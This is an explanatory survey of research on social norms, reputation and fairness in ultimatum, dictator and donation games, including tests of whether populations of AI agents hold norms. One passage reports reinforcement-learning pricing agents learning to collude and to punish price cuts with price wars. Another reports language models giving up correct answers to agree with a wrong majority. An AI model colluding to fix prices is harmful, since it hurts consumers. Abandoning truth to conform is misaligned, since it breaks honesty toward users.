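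The comparison between dictators and proposers is the weakest part of the evidence. Even a proposer with stable preferences and little guilt has a good reason to offer more than a dictator gives, since a responder can refuse. An experiment by Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang avoids this problem by comparing dictators only with other dictators. Some dictators could either take 6 dollars and leave the recipient 1, or split the money so that each got 5. According to Bicchieri, 74 per cent chose the even split. Others knew only that they would get 6 from one option and 5 from the other, and that the recipient's share was equally likely to be 1 or 5. They could find out the recipient's share under each option, privately and for free, but 56 per cent took the 6 dollars without looking.

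In Fehr and Schmidt's model, a dictator who chooses 5 each over 6 for themselves and 1 for the other person must have a beta above 0.2, because 6 − 5β must be less than 5. Taking the 6 without looking at the other person's amount requires a beta below 0.2. If the two groups were alike, at least 30 per cent of people would need a beta both above and below 0.2. Bicchieri's explanation is that the dictators who could see the amounts knew that a norm applied to them, while the others could avoid finding out whether it did.

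This is plausible, but little of the explanation comes from the formula. If *N* stays at 5 in both versions, Bicchieri's *k* has to be both above and below 0.25, which is the same contradiction. The explanation depends on *N* changing or ceasing to apply, and expectations aren't a variable in the formula, so a modeller has to work out *N* from the situation first. Bicchieri complains that economists have no way of predicting preferences from contexts, but the formula likewise gives no way of predicting norms from contexts.

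However, researchers can ask people about *N*, which they can't do with an envy weight. Bicchieri surveyed 126 students about a dictator game with 10 dollars. About 68 per cent thought an even split was fair, but 56 per cent expected most people to keep everything, and only 13 per cent expected an even split to be the most common choice. Low giving in dictator games is easier to understand if many people think sharing is right but don't expect others to do it. The students could also say which divisions they would cancel as outside observers. Their views of what was common, rather than what was fair, predicted whether they would punish anyone.

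Sensitivity to norms, *k*, is harder to measure. Jiménez-Buedo (2026), in *Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games*, doubts that these games measure it at all, because researchers treat the same amounts of money as measures of altruism, generosity and compliance without agreeing on what these terms mean.

Economists can reply that preferences are stable but include a wish to look good. Andreoni and Bernheim (2009), in *Social Image and the 50-50 Norm*, accept that a concern for fairness alone doesn't explain why so many dictators give exactly half. They add a wish to be seen as fair, which makes behaviour depend on what an audience can observe. An experiment by John Kagel and colleagues fits this account. Proposers divided chips worth three times as much to them as to the responder, and only the proposers knew it. An equal division of the money would have given the responder 75 per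 cent of the chips. Proposers offered about 47 per cent, which looked fair to someone who didn't know what the chips were worth, and responders refused only 8 per cent of offers.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011) describes an experiment by Bicchieri and Alex Chavez that also gives this reply some support. Proposers could offer 5 dollars out of 10, offer 2, or let a coin decide between the two. Most participants thought that both the even split and the coin were fair. Proposers used the coin most often when responders could see that they had used it. When responders knew about the coin but couldn't tell whether it had produced an offer of 2 dollars, the most common choice was to offer 2 outright. The participants' shared idea of fairness was the same in both cases, but the chance of being caught was different. Bicchieri's account can explain this if people comply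 because they expect punishment, but the wish to look fair explains it just as well.

In *Fairness and Social Norms*, the philosopher Hausman (2008) praises Bicchieri's theory of norms but argues that it also needs a theory of fairness to explain the ultimatum game results.

### Changing what people expect

A more direct test is to change people's expectations while keeping the offers the same. In *Expect the Worst! Expectations and Social Interactive Decision Making*, Giorgetta, Grecucci and colleagues (2021) had 38 students respond to offers from two groups of proposers. They told the students that one group usually offered 4 or 5 euros out of 10 and the other usually offered 1 or 2, but both groups made the same 20 offers, four each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 euros. The students refused more of the low offers when they came from the supposedly generous group, and the difference was clearest at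 2 euros.

A fixed alpha can't explain this, because the same person saw the same offers in both conditions. Vavra, Chang and Sanfey (2018), in *Expectations in the Ultimatum Game*, likewise argue that people refuse offers because the offers fall short of what they expected. But neither result shows that a norm influenced the refusals. Giorgetta and colleagues told students what proposers usually did but not what anyone approved of, so the students may just have been disappointed. The students' choices also had no effect on their pay, since each received 10 euros, though they didn't know this while playing.

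Bicchieri and Xiao (2007), in *Do the right thing*, separated the two kinds of expectation. They told some dictators what most earlier participants had done, told others what most had thought people ought to do, and told others both. Each kind of information affected giving when nothing contradicted it, but when the two conflicted, only what others had done made a difference. This supports Bicchieri's claim that people won't follow a norm if they think others are ignoring it. It gives weaker support to her claim that people also need to believe that others expect them to comply.

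In some cases people seem not to need that belief. Yan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *A norm about harvest division is maintained by a desire to follow tradition*, studied Derung villagers in southern China who farm together and traditionally give each household an equal share of the harvest, even if one household sent more workers. In an anonymous ultimatum game about a rice harvest, the proposer's household had supplied two workers and the responder's one. Of 72 villagers surveyed afterwards, 52 thought dividing by labour was best, and 51 correctly guessed that most others thought so too. Yet 57 per cent of the 21 proposers offered half the rice. Responders were as willing to accept a third as a half, though Yan and colleagues couldn't tell whether proposers knew that.

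Eight proposers offered half although they preferred division by labour and believed most others preferred it too. They all said they were following tradition. In interviews about real harvests, few villagers expected anyone to mind if they divided the harvest differently. By Bicchieri's definition, they were following a descriptive norm, a pattern that people copy because it is common, rather than a social norm. An agent programmed to follow a rule only when others expect it to would not reproduce these villagers' behaviour.

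### A definition without beliefs

Bicchieri's conditions are difficult to apply to agents whose beliefs are unknown, or that may have none. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) therefore proposes a definition based only on behaviour, adapted from research on animals. Under this definition, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a norm if the members maintain it by how they react to one another, and if similar groups could have settled on a different one. To maintain a regularity, members must be able to affect each other, act as if something is at stake for them, and have some way to reward or punish each other through that stake.

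Anagnou and Salge turn this into three tests:

1. **Regularity.** See whether behaviour becomes more alike across the population.
2. **Social maintenance.** Take away the members' means of rewarding and punishing each other, and see whether the regularity disappears. If it persists, find out whether the same community enforced it in the past, in which case it still counts.
3. **Multiple equilibria.** Run the system many times from similar starting conditions, and see whether it settles on different behaviour in different runs.

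When animals in a dry landscape all drink at the same water source, their shared behavior fails the maintenance test because they would drink there however the others reacted. Shared behavior also fails the test when agents each learn the best response to a fixed environment on their own and happen to learn the same behavior.

The race for speed among trading firms comes closer to being a social norm. Firms that react to price changes milliseconds before their rivals take the profit, so each firm's speed affects what the others earn. A dedicated cable between Chicago and New York cut the round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links soon cut it to 8.5. No firm would pay for this without competitors, so the pressure is social. But the race fails the multiple-equilibria test, because every market of this design moves toward the highest speed that technology allows. A group of firms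 couldn't stay slower, because the first to speed up would take the others' profits and they would have no way to punish it.

Pricing programs that learn to collude meet the definition of a norm. Emilio Calvano and colleagues had reinforcement-learning agents set prices repeatedly in a simulated market. The agents learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to respond to a price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with identical settings, they settled on different prices. More than one outcome was stable because these agents, unlike the trading firms, could punish each other. Their price fixing counts as a norm because the definition covers rules that a group enforces, whether or not anyone thinks they are fair.

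In a survey of more than 300 Indian villages, almost everyone within a village divided the harvest between landowner and labourer on the same terms, but the terms differed between villages with similar soil and rainfall. The risk of a failed harvest helps explain why people share the crop, but it doesn't determine the shares.

Anagnou and Salge took these cases from published research that was not designed for their tests, so some of their verdicts are judgements about what an intervention would show. Naming games, one of their cases, show how much a verdict can depend on the details of an experiment. In one experiment, 24 language-model agents met in pairs and earned points for choosing the same name for an object. The agents agreed on a name in every run, but the name varied between runs, so the result passes. A later study with two words to choose from found that above a certain population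 size, every run that reached agreement settled on the same word. The threshold ranged from two agents to around ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. By this definition, the shared word is a norm only in populations below the threshold.

### Agents trained on the same text

Suppose a hundred copies of one language model play ultimatum games with each other, and every proposer offers half because the model learned from text in which people do so. To apply Bicchieri's definition, a researcher could tell the proposers that others usually keep 90 per cent and that nobody minds. If they still offer half, they have a habit that doesn't depend on others. If their offers drop, they are behaving like people with conditional preferences, but they may not expect anything of each other and may just be producing what people with such expectations would have written. The researcher would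 need to establish what counts as an expectation in a language model before deciding whether the agents meet Bicchieri's definition.

To apply Anagnou and Salge's tests, a researcher can remove the responders' power to refuse offers. If proposers still offer half, the agents aren't holding each other to the rule of equal splits, and if they never did, the rule isn't a norm among them. Anagnou and Salge call such a pattern an "emulated regularity". People once enforced the rule on each other, and the model reproduces the result without enforcement among the agents.

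In experiments by Xiaochen Zhu and colleagues, language models often gave up a correct answer after reading that several other participants had all given the same wrong one. The other participants were only lines of text, so they could not react to the model, reward it or punish it. Anagnou and Salge attribute this conformity to the model's training, because nothing in the instructions asked for it. They suggest that such a tendency could become the basis of a real norm if the agents could punish disagreement.

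Equal splits could likewise pass the maintenance test, if proposers offered half only while responders could refuse less. But the rule would still fail as a norm if every run ended at half, because no other division would be possible. Whether it fails then depends largely on whether the training text counts as a starting condition. Copies of one model may always settle on an even split, while populations trained on different text might settle on different divisions. The multiple-equilibria test could also exclude too much. If an even split is so obvious that every group of strangers arrives at it, it would not qualify as a norm even in a group that punished every departure from it.

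Anagnou and Salge agree with the objection that training is itself a form of enforcement, since developers reward the answers that people prefer, but they point out that this reward ends before the agents meet. When agents instead learn by reinforcement together, each agent's actions change the rewards the others receive during training. The agents in Harvest that learned to eat more slowly because their neighbours fined them were maintaining a rule in this sense.

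The Derung example shows why the history of a rule matters. Like the trained agents, the Derung divide equally without anyone policing it. Villages downstream divided by labour instead, so a different rule was clearly possible. By Anagnou and Salge's definition, household division is a norm if the villagers once enforced it, which Yan and colleagues did not establish. The trained agents have no past as a community in which they enforced equal division.

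Bicchieri's definition better explains rules that people avoid having to follow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a report that the Ik, who were starving hunter-gatherers, hunted alone so that nobody could expect a share of the catch. An observer looking for a regular pattern of sharing would have found little, but the expectation of sharing explains why they hunted alone.

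## Reputation as a record of past conduct

A responder who refuses a low offer can make up the loss if later proposers hear about the refusal and offer more than they otherwise would. Reputation in this simplest sense is a record of what someone did or accepted. Nobody has to judge whether the conduct was right, and the people who consult it can be entirely selfish.

### Refusal as an investment

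*Fairness Versus Reason in the Ultimatum Game* (Nowak, Page and Sigmund, 2000) presents the best-known model of this idea. Each agent has a fixed strategy, made up of the share it offers as proposer (*p*) and the smallest share it accepts as responder (*q*). Agents play both roles equally often, and strategies that earn more become more common.

The mechanism is easiest to see when agents dividing 10 dollars can offer or demand only 1 or 4. Selfish agents offer 1 and accept 1. Fair agents offer 4 and refuse 1. Easygoing agents offer 4 but would accept 1. Agents that offer 1 and demand 4 soon die out. When two agents meet, each proposes once.

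Without information about past deals, selfish agents eventually win. Two fair agents earn 10 dollars each from a meeting, 6 as proposer and 4 as responder. A selfish agent that meets a fair one earns only 4, because the fair agent refuses its offer, so a few selfish agents can't get established among fair ones. Easygoing agents can get established because they earn as much as fair agents, and slightly more when they receive an occasional low offer. Once easygoing agents make up more than two thirds of a population of fair and easygoing agents, selfish agents can invade, since a selfish agent earns 13 dollars from meeting an easygoing one.

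Suppose that proposers who normally offer 4 dollars sometimes learn that a responder would accept less, and that they offer such responders 3 on average. A fair agent that meets an easygoing one earns 11 dollars, and the easygoing one earns 9. Easygoing agents therefore become less common among fair ones, which prevents the increase in their numbers that had let selfish agents spread. Nowak and colleagues found that even a very small cut in offers has this effect. An entirely selfish population is also stable, so the outcome depends on the starting mix. In this example, a mix of fair and selfish agents becomes entirely fair if more than 30 per cent are fair at the start.

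The full model allows any share, from nothing to the whole sum. In the simulations, 100 agents each proposed and responded about 50 times per generation. A proposer offered its own *p* or the lowest amount it knew the responder had accepted, whichever was smaller. One time in ten, it lowered its *p* by up to a tenth of the sum to find responders who would accept less. News of each accepted deal reached a fraction *w* of the population. When *w* was zero, offers and minimums fell close to zero. As *w* rose, both approached half the sum, with the minimum slightly below the offer. More games per agent also led to fairer divisions.

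If a responder in this simulation usually gets 4 dollars out of 10 and is now offered 3 as a test, refusing costs 3 dollars. Accepting puts a 3 on the responder's record, and every later proposer who hears of it will offer 3 instead of 4. Refusing therefore pays if it prevents more than three such cuts. For a responder with 49 offers still to come, it pays if news of the deal would reach more than about 6 per cent of the population. But this works only if there are proposers willing to offer 4 to someone with a clean record. Among agents who all offer 1, refusing gains nothing, because no proposer in the simulation ever offers more than its own *p*.

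The even split depends partly on Nowak and colleagues' assumption that *p* and *q* add up to 1 or less, so an agent can't demand more as a responder than it keeps as a proposer. Under this restriction, if offers and minimums are equal, neither can exceed one half. Without it, as they acknowledge, proposers who know every responder's minimum end up offering almost the whole sum, because the responder is in effect making the offer. Reputation therefore explains why responders get more than a token amount, but not why they get only half.

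In this model, the same two agents never need to meet twice. When they do meet repeatedly, their shared history can serve as a reputation. Mandal, Patra and Chakraborty (2026), in *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game*, studied pairs in which each side reacts only to the other's last move. In a single round, only low offers with low demands are stable, but repetition lets fair pairs resist unfair newcomers. In games expected to be short, fairness does best when both sides copy the partner's last move; in longer ones, it does best when the proposer copies and the responder always demands half. *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm* (2026) reports that reinforcement learners can also come to refuse low offers to get better ones later.

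### How people manage their own record

In *The nature of human altruism*, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) report an experiment testing whether responders act on this logic. Under each of two conditions, participants played ten ultimatum games, dividing 10 units of money with a new partner each time. Proposers could see how the responder had reacted to earlier offers in only one of the conditions. Responders stated the smallest amount they would accept in each game.

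Responders' average minimum was about 3 units without records. It rose to more than 4 as soon as records became visible, and it fell just as quickly for participants who started with visible records and then played without them. Of the 94 responders, 82 per cent set a higher minimum when proposers could see their record, and nearly all the others kept theirs about the same.

The jump is good evidence that people refuse low offers to build a reputation when they can. But most of the minimum was there without that incentive. It was already 3, whereas Nowak and colleagues' model puts it near zero when players have no information about past conduct. One explanation is that people acquired their dislike of low offers in a world where refusals usually became known, and brought it with them into the laboratory. Fehr and Fischbacher answer that the participants clearly understood when their reputation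 was at stake and when it wasn't. That rules out simple confusion, but people could still have an ingrained dislike of low offers and add some calculation about their reputation.

Fehr and Fischbacher also found that proposers raised their next offer by 7 per cent of the sum after a refusal. The next responder was a different person, so when no record is kept, a refusal mostly benefits someone else. A record lets the person who refused get part of the benefit.

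Players benefit from a reputation for toughness in bargaining, but from a reputation for generosity in the donation game. The benefit of looking generous makes donors' motives hard to identify, because a donor who helps a generous recipient may be rewarding generosity or may just want to look generous to the next donor. Engelmann and Fischbacher (2009), in *Indirect reciprocity and strategic reputation building in an experimental helping game*, separated the two motives by hiding some of the records of past conduct.

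Eighty students in Zurich, in groups of 16, played 80 rounds in which they were randomly paired and randomly assigned to be donor or recipient. A donor who helped lost 6 points, and the recipient gained 15. Each student had a score, the number of times they had helped in their last five turns as donor. Donors could see a student's score in only one half of the experiment, and the students knew this from the start. During the other half, helping could not improve a student's reputation.

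When donors could see the recipient's score, those whose own scores were visible helped 74 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for those whose scores were hidden. Both groups helped high scorers more often, so some people practise indirect reciprocity, rewarding those who have helped others, even when they have nothing to gain. But the chance to build a reputation doubled the rate of helping. Donors with hidden scores also helped 32 per cent of the time when the recipient's score was hidden too, so some of the helping did not depend on anyone's record.

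A dislike of unequal outcomes doesn't explain why donors favoured students with higher scores. Up to a score of 4, students with higher scores earned more on average, so a donor who wanted to reduce inequality would have favoured the low scorers.

The students managed their scores with some care. A score of 4 out of 5 was worth the most, at 2.42 points per round compared with 1.92 for a perfect score, and it was also the most common visible score. The most common hidden score was 0. Twenty of the 80 students never helped while their scores were hidden but helped several times while they were visible.

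These results pose a problem for the idea that indirect reciprocity evolved because it benefits the people who practise it. Students who looked after their own score and ignored other people's earned 1.23 times their group's average. Those who rewarded good scores and made little effort to manage their own earned 0.69 times the average. If higher earnings made a strategy spread, the first group's strategy would take over, leaving nobody to reward good scores. Engelmann and Fischbacher suggest that reciprocal players might survive if the records were more detailed. In their experiment, refusing to help a miser counted the same as any other refusal, whereas under some other rules the score for an act depends on its circumstances.

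A record made in one game can also affect behaviour in another. Fehr and Fischbacher describe an experiment that alternated a public goods game with a donation game. Donors were less likely to help people who had just failed to contribute to the public good, and this strongly increased cooperation in later rounds.

### Fair offers without any record

Refusals might also have evolved among strangers. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, kept the strategies *p* and *q*, but removed all information about past deals and gave chance a larger role. In their simulation, each of 100 agents plays every other agent in both roles. A random agent then dies and is usually replaced by a copy of another. Agents that earn more are more likely to be copied, though only slightly when selection is weak. Occasionally the replacement is instead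 a mutant with a random strategy.

Suppose mutations are so rare that at most two strategies exist at once. One agent offers and demands 3 dollars out of 10, and the other offers and demands 2. When the first agent proposes, it keeps 7 dollars and the other gets 3. When the second proposes, the first refuses, and both get nothing. The fairer agent comes out ahead by 7 to 3 because its refusal cost it 2 dollars and its rival 8. An agent that offers and demands more beats a wider range of rivals, but by smaller margins. Against a random rival, it is best to offer and demand one third of the total.

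When mutations are very frequent, agents face every kind of strategy at once, and the best strategy is to offer half and accept anything. Between these extremes, if selection is weak and the population size *N* times the mutation rate *u* is above 1, the most common strategy is

$$p = \frac{1+Nu}{4+2Nu}, \qquad q = \frac{1}{2+Nu}$$

With 100 agents and a mutation rate of 2 per cent, the model gives an offer of 37.5 per cent and a minimum of 25 per cent, close to what people do.

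Rand and colleagues derived two predictions from the model. People should offer and demand more if they come from surroundings where it is hard to tell who is successful, which corresponds to weak selection. They should offer more, but not demand more, if the people around them behave inconsistently, which corresponds to frequent mutation. Both predictions held among 140 people who played an online ultimatum game over 40 cents and answered a survey question on each point. This support is modest because a single question about whether first impressions are accurate is a very indirect measure of a mutation rate.

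Akdeniz and van Veelen (2021), in *Evolution and the ultimatum game*, argue that the result comes mostly from how the model generates mutants. Mutants' strategies are drawn at random between 0 and 1, so the average mutant offers and demands half. In a population with low minimums, mutation alone pushes the minimums up. When Akdeniz and van Veelen let mutants differ only slightly from their parents, average offers and minimums dropped considerably. Weaker selection can bring them back up, but with weak enough selection a modeller can get any average between zero and one half, so matching the human average is weak evidence for the model. Rand and colleagues had also tried small mutations and reported qualitatively similar results, so the disagreement is about how large the effect is and what causes it.

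The best way to tell the two explanations apart is to look at how minimums vary from person to person. Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that if refusing never benefits the responder, chance may keep some high minimums in the population, but zero should be the most common minimum and higher ones should be steadily rarer. In their pooled data from eight experiments, more people set a minimum between 25 and 50 per cent of the sum than below 25 per cent. They conclude that being someone who refuses must bring some benefit, as it does in Nowak and colleagues' model. The argument is strong against models of selfish people making mistakes but less decisive against Rand and colleagues, whose simulations often had a most common minimum above zero, because in a small population an agent can gain from a refusal that hurts a rival more than itself.

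The chance explanation fits less well with the variation within and between groups. With weak selection and rare mutation, nearly everyone in a simulated population plays the same strategy at any given time, but that strategy changes widely over the generations. In human populations, by contrast, individuals differ greatly and groups differ much less. A further test would compare communities where news travels well with communities where it doesn't. If reputation is the cause, minimums should be higher where news travels well. Rand and colleagues' model gives no reason to expect this difference, because news plays no part in it.

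Akdeniz and van Veelen also rebuilt the reputation model without the restriction that *p* and *q* add up to at most 1. Proposers learned a responder's minimum with a fixed probability and could raise their offers to meet it. When this probability was higher, average minimums were higher, and even proposers without information offered more because they might be facing someone who would refuse a low offer. Any visible sign that a person would refuse a low offer has the same effect as a record of past deals, so they prefer to call the mechanism commitment.

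Other explanations involve neither a record nor luck. In *Egalitarianism and Evolution*, Torsell (2026) let selfish agents compete with inequality-averse agents in a bargaining game where both sides name their demands at once. Pairs played repeatedly and learned during play. The inequality-averse agents took over the population under a wide range of assumptions, but this result depended on the learning.

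### Accepting an unfair offer some of the time

The designer of an artificial agent can write a policy of refusal into it. The obvious policy is to refuse anything below half. Proposers who know about this policy will offer half, but the responder gets nothing from a proposer who sincerely believes that 4 dollars out of 10 is fair. One proposed alternative is to accept unfair offers sometimes, but not so often that the proposer gains by making them. It grew out of an idea by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky.

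Suppose the responder considers 5 dollars fair and receives an offer of 2. The proposer would keep 8. If the responder accepts with a probability of exactly 5/8, the proposer earns 5 on average, the same as from an even split. The responder therefore accepts slightly less often than that. At 60 per cent, the proposer averages 4.80 dollars and the responder 1.20. In general, if the sum is *M*, the responder's fair share is *F* and the offer is *s*, the probability of accepting must stay just below

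$$\frac{M-F}{M-s}$$

| Offer | Accept with a probability just under | Responder's average earnings, just under |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83% | 3.33 |
| 3 | 71% | 2.14 |
| 2 | 62.5% | 1.25 |
| 1 | 56% | 0.56 |

The margin below the limit should grow as the offer shrinks, so that proposers do worse the less they offer.

This strategy works only if the proposer knows the responder's policy before making the offer. If the proposer doesn't, refusing an offer of 2 dollars three times in eight just costs the responder 75 cents on average. A short record of past deals also reveals the policy poorly, because a responder who accepts such offers 60 per cent of the time will accept three in a row about one time in five and appear to accept every low offer. The strategy would do even worse against the proposers in Nowak and colleagues' simulation, who offer no more than the lowest amount they know a responder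 has accepted. It suits agents that can inspect each other's code or long histories of play better than it suits strangers.

One objection in the online discussion *Probabilistic Negotiation* is that the strategy assumes communication and reliable commitment, which the usual ultimatum experiment lacks, and that an overoptimistic proposer may make a low offer and hope to get lucky. A responder with a firm threshold removes that hope but earns nothing from offers below the threshold.

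The policy also needs a separate definition of the fair share. The formula applies equally to a responder who considers 9 dollars fair, who would accept an even split with a probability just under 1/5. *Cooperative Oracles*, a formal treatment of Yudkowsky's idea, accordingly gives each player its own "fair set", the outcomes in which that player does not feel exploited.

When two agents disagree about what is fair, they lose part of the money. Suppose the proposer thinks the responder should get 4 dollars and the responder thinks 5. If the proposer offers 4, the responder accepts about five times in six. On average, the proposer gets just under 5 dollars, the responder gets 3.33, and the remaining 1.67 is lost when the responder refuses. If the proposer thinks 2 is fair and offers that, the average loss rises to 3.75.

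A proposer that cares only about money would give way and offer 5, since keeping 5 dollars for certain is better than averaging slightly less. But a responder can exploit this by exaggerating. If it claims that 6 dollars is fair, an offer of 5 succeeds just under four times in five and earns the proposer just under 4 on average, so the proposer offers 6 and keeps 4. Exaggerating stops being profitable only if the proposer keeps offering 5 anyway, in which case the responder averages just under 4 dollars instead of the 5 it could have had. Both agents therefore have to stick to their own idea of the fair share, even when giving way would earn them slightly more, and each has to know that the other will.

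## Reputation as a judgement of good and bad

In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, refusing to help a miser lowered a student's score just as much as refusing to help someone generous. Outside the laboratory, people who hear of a refusal can also ask whom the donor refused. To use the answer, they need an assessment rule, which assigns a good or bad reputation based on an action and its circumstances. Much of the literature calls these rules "social norms", but they are not norms in Bicchieri's sense, because they cover only how observers judge an act, and an agent can apply one without expecting anything of anyone.

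In the standard models, agents play the donation game and each has either a good or a bad reputation. Observers judge a donor by whether the donor helped and by the recipient's reputation. That makes four cases and 16 possible rules, but most research focuses on the four rules that *Indirect Reciprocity with Environmental Feedback* (2026) describes. These rules differ only in how they judge donors whose recipients have a bad reputation.

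| Assessment rule | Donor helps a good recipient | Donor refuses a good recipient | Donor helps a bad recipient | Donor refuses a bad recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | good | bad | good | bad |
| Simple standing | good | bad | good | good |
| Stern judging | good | bad | bad | good |
| Shunning | good | bad | bad | bad |

Suppose Bob has a bad reputation because he never helps anyone. He asks Ann for help and she refuses. Later he asks again and she helps him. Under image scoring, Ann has a bad reputation after refusing and a good one after helping, regardless of Bob's reputation. Under simple standing, she has a good reputation throughout, because she can lose it only by refusing to help a good person. Under stern judging, she has a good reputation after refusing Bob and loses it by helping him, because she is rewarding someone who helps nobody. Under shunning, she has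 a bad reputation both times, because any dealings with Bob count against her.

### Why a refusal needs an excuse

Suppose a donor gives up 1 point to help and the recipient gains 3. The next person who could help Ann is a discriminator, who helps people with a good name and refuses everyone else. Under image scoring, if Ann refuses Bob, she keeps 1 point but gets a bad name and loses the 3 points she would have got from the discriminator. If she is selfish, she therefore helps him. If everyone does the same, Bob gets as much help as anyone and has no reason to change. *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity* calls this the Achilles heel of image scoring. *Learning to cooperate in a changing world* (2026) points out that observers who use image scoring can't tell a donor who punishes a free rider from one who exploits a generous person.

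Mistakes do further damage. Suppose everyone is a discriminator, one attempt to help in a hundred fails, and observers get one verdict in a hundred wrong. A donor who tries to help then ends up with a good name 98.02 per cent of the time. Under image scoring, a donor who refuses a bad recipient gets a good name only through an observer's mistake, which happens 1 per cent of the time. The share of agents with a good name, *g*, therefore settles where

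$$g = 0.9802\,g + 0.01\,(1-g)$$

which is at about 34 per cent. Each failed attempt to help gives someone a bad name, the next discriminator refuses that person and gets a bad name too, and so on. Under stern judging, refusing a bad recipient earns a good name 99 per cent of the time. Replacing 0.01 with 0.99 in the equation puts *g* at 98 per cent. In this example shunning does as badly as image scoring, and simple standing does as well as stern judging. The rules in each pair differ only over helping a bad recipient, which discriminators never do.

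Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa searched for rules that keep cooperation stable. They let the judgement depend on the donor's own reputation as well, which multiplied the number of possible rules. According to *Justified defection is neither justified nor unjustified in indirect reciprocity* (Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani, 2020), the search covered 4,096 candidates and found eight that worked, now known as the "leading eight". Under all eight, donors earn a good reputation by helping a good recipient and a bad one by refusing. A good donor who refuses to help a bad recipient keeps a good reputation. The rules differ on how to judge a good donor who helps a bad recipient, a bad donor who helps a bad recipient, and a bad donor who refuses to help a bad recipient. Each of these three cases can be judged good or bad, which gives eight rules, including stern judging and simple standing.

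### When observers disagree

The calculation above assumed that reputations are public, so everyone has the same opinion of each agent, perhaps because gossip spreads widely or a central register records the judgements. When reputations are private, each observer forms their own opinion, and one disagreement can lead to others. Suppose Dan knows that Bob never helps, but Carol doesn't know this and thinks Bob is good. Ann then refuses to help Bob. Under simple standing or stern judging, Dan judges Ann good, while Carol judges her bad. Carol later refuses to help Ann, and Dan judges Carol bad because he thinks Ann is good. *Artificial Agents Mitigate the Punishment Dilemma of Indirect Reciprocity* (Pires and Santos, 2025) studies this problem, in which observers mistake a punishment for an unprovoked refusal and punish it in turn.

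Stern judging is affected especially badly. If opinions have become no better than coin flips, half of all observers think well of a recipient and disapprove of an agent who never helps, while the other half approve. Half also approve of an agent who always helps. Reputations then carry no information, so discriminators can't tell the two agents apart.

In Pires and Santos's simulated population of 100 agents, cooperation with private reputations stayed close to zero under simple standing, stern judging and shunning, even when recipients gained far more from help than donors gave up. Cooperation was higher under image scoring, but still below 65 per cent. *Convergence of reputations under indirect reciprocity* (2024) notes that reputations under image scoring develop in the same way whether they are public or private, because the recipient's reputation doesn't affect the judgement. By contrast,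 the rules that excuse punishment depend on the recipient's reputation, which observers can disagree about when reputations are private.

A team led by Yukari Jessica Tham proposed a remedy in 2026, according to Kobe University's account of the research. In most models, an observer who sees Ann refuse to help Bob updates only Ann's reputation. Tham's team let observers update Bob's too. Under the most effective version, "recipient image scoring", a person who receives help gets a good reputation and a person who doesn't gets a bad one. Carol would lower her opinion of Bob when she saw Ann refuse him, and would then agree with Dan without talking to anyone. The team tested more than a million combinations of rules and found 61 that were both stable and highly cooperative, all of which included some updating of the recipient's reputation.

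Recipient image scoring could harm innocent people's reputations. If a free rider refuses to help a generous person for no reason, observers who use this rule think less of the generous person. Tham warns that this tendency could contribute to exclusion and bullying, and says that whether people judge recipients this way remains to be tested.

### Groups of three

In the donation game, Ann can refuse Bob without hurting anyone else, but in a public goods game she can punish a free rider only by withholding money that would also have gone to the other members. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, worked out which assessment rules could still sustain cooperation. In their main model, three players each contribute 1 unit or nothing to a pool, which is multiplied by a factor *R*. Observers consider a player's action, the player's reputation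 and how many of the other two players have good reputations.

With *R* at 2, Wei and colleagues found 656 stable combinations of an assessment rule and a cooperative strategy. With *R* at 1.1, only 128 remained, and these still gave players more than 90 per cent of the highest possible gain. Wei and colleagues summarise the pattern these combinations share as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Players contribute when both of the others have good reputations. If either has a bad reputation, a player with a good reputation does not contribute, and observers approve.

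Players hold back when even one of the others is bad, which stops a lone free rider from profiting. If *R* is 1.1 and two players contribute while the third does not, each of the three gets 0.73 back, so the contributors lose 0.27 each and the free rider gains 0.73. The 128 rules vary freely in how they treat groups with two bad players, because such groups are rare when free riders can't spread.

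This strictness can backfire in 12 of the 128 combinations, where players with a bad name find it hard or impossible to regain a good one when few good players are left. If the share of good players falls below a tipping point, nearly everyone ends up with a bad name and contributions stop. In the corresponding two-player models with public reputations, the share always returns to the same level wherever it starts. Observers who sometimes give a good name by mistake make free riders harder to spot, but they can also help a population recover.

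### The rules people use

All these results come from mathematics and simulation. To find out which rules people use, Yamamoto, Suzuki and Umetani recruited 600 people in Japan, 200 for each of three scenarios. In one, a restaurant worker asks a colleague to take over a night shift. The worker is either popular for covering other people's shifts or unpopular for skipping their own, and the colleague either agrees or refuses. The other scenarios concern a neighbour who wants advice and a player in a donation game.

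Participants approved of helping, even when the recipient had a bad reputation, and disapproved of refusing a good recipient. When the colleague refused a bad recipient, most ratings fell in the middle of the scale. If some participants had used image scoring and others simple standing, the ratings would have peaked at both ends, so participants seem to have withheld judgement.

Yamamoto and colleagues present this as a departure from theory, which requires observers to approve of such refusals. The conflict may be smaller than it looks, because if observers who withhold judgement leave the donor's reputation unchanged, a good donor who refuses a bad recipient keeps a good reputation, which is all the leading eight require in this case. Yamamoto and colleagues themselves note that the participants' judgements match one of the eight.

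A later experiment supports this reading. Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki (2025), in *Gradual reputation dynamics evolve and sustain cooperation in indirect reciprocity*, used 18 scenarios in which donors and recipients could each have a good, bad or neutral reputation. Helping raised a donor's reputation by only one step, so a single act never turned a bad reputation into a good one. Refusing to help lowered it by one step, unless the recipient had a bad reputation, in which case the donor's reputation did not change.

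Yamamoto, Okada and Suzuki then simulated a population that judged in this way. At first, agents that never helped took over. Agents that helped only those with a neutral reputation came next, and cooperation rose to about a third. Finally, agents that helped those with either a good or a neutral reputation took over, and nearly everyone cooperated. The simulation included mistakes and a small, steady flow of newcomers with random strategies. Without the mistakes and newcomers, the strategy of helping only neutral agents was stable.

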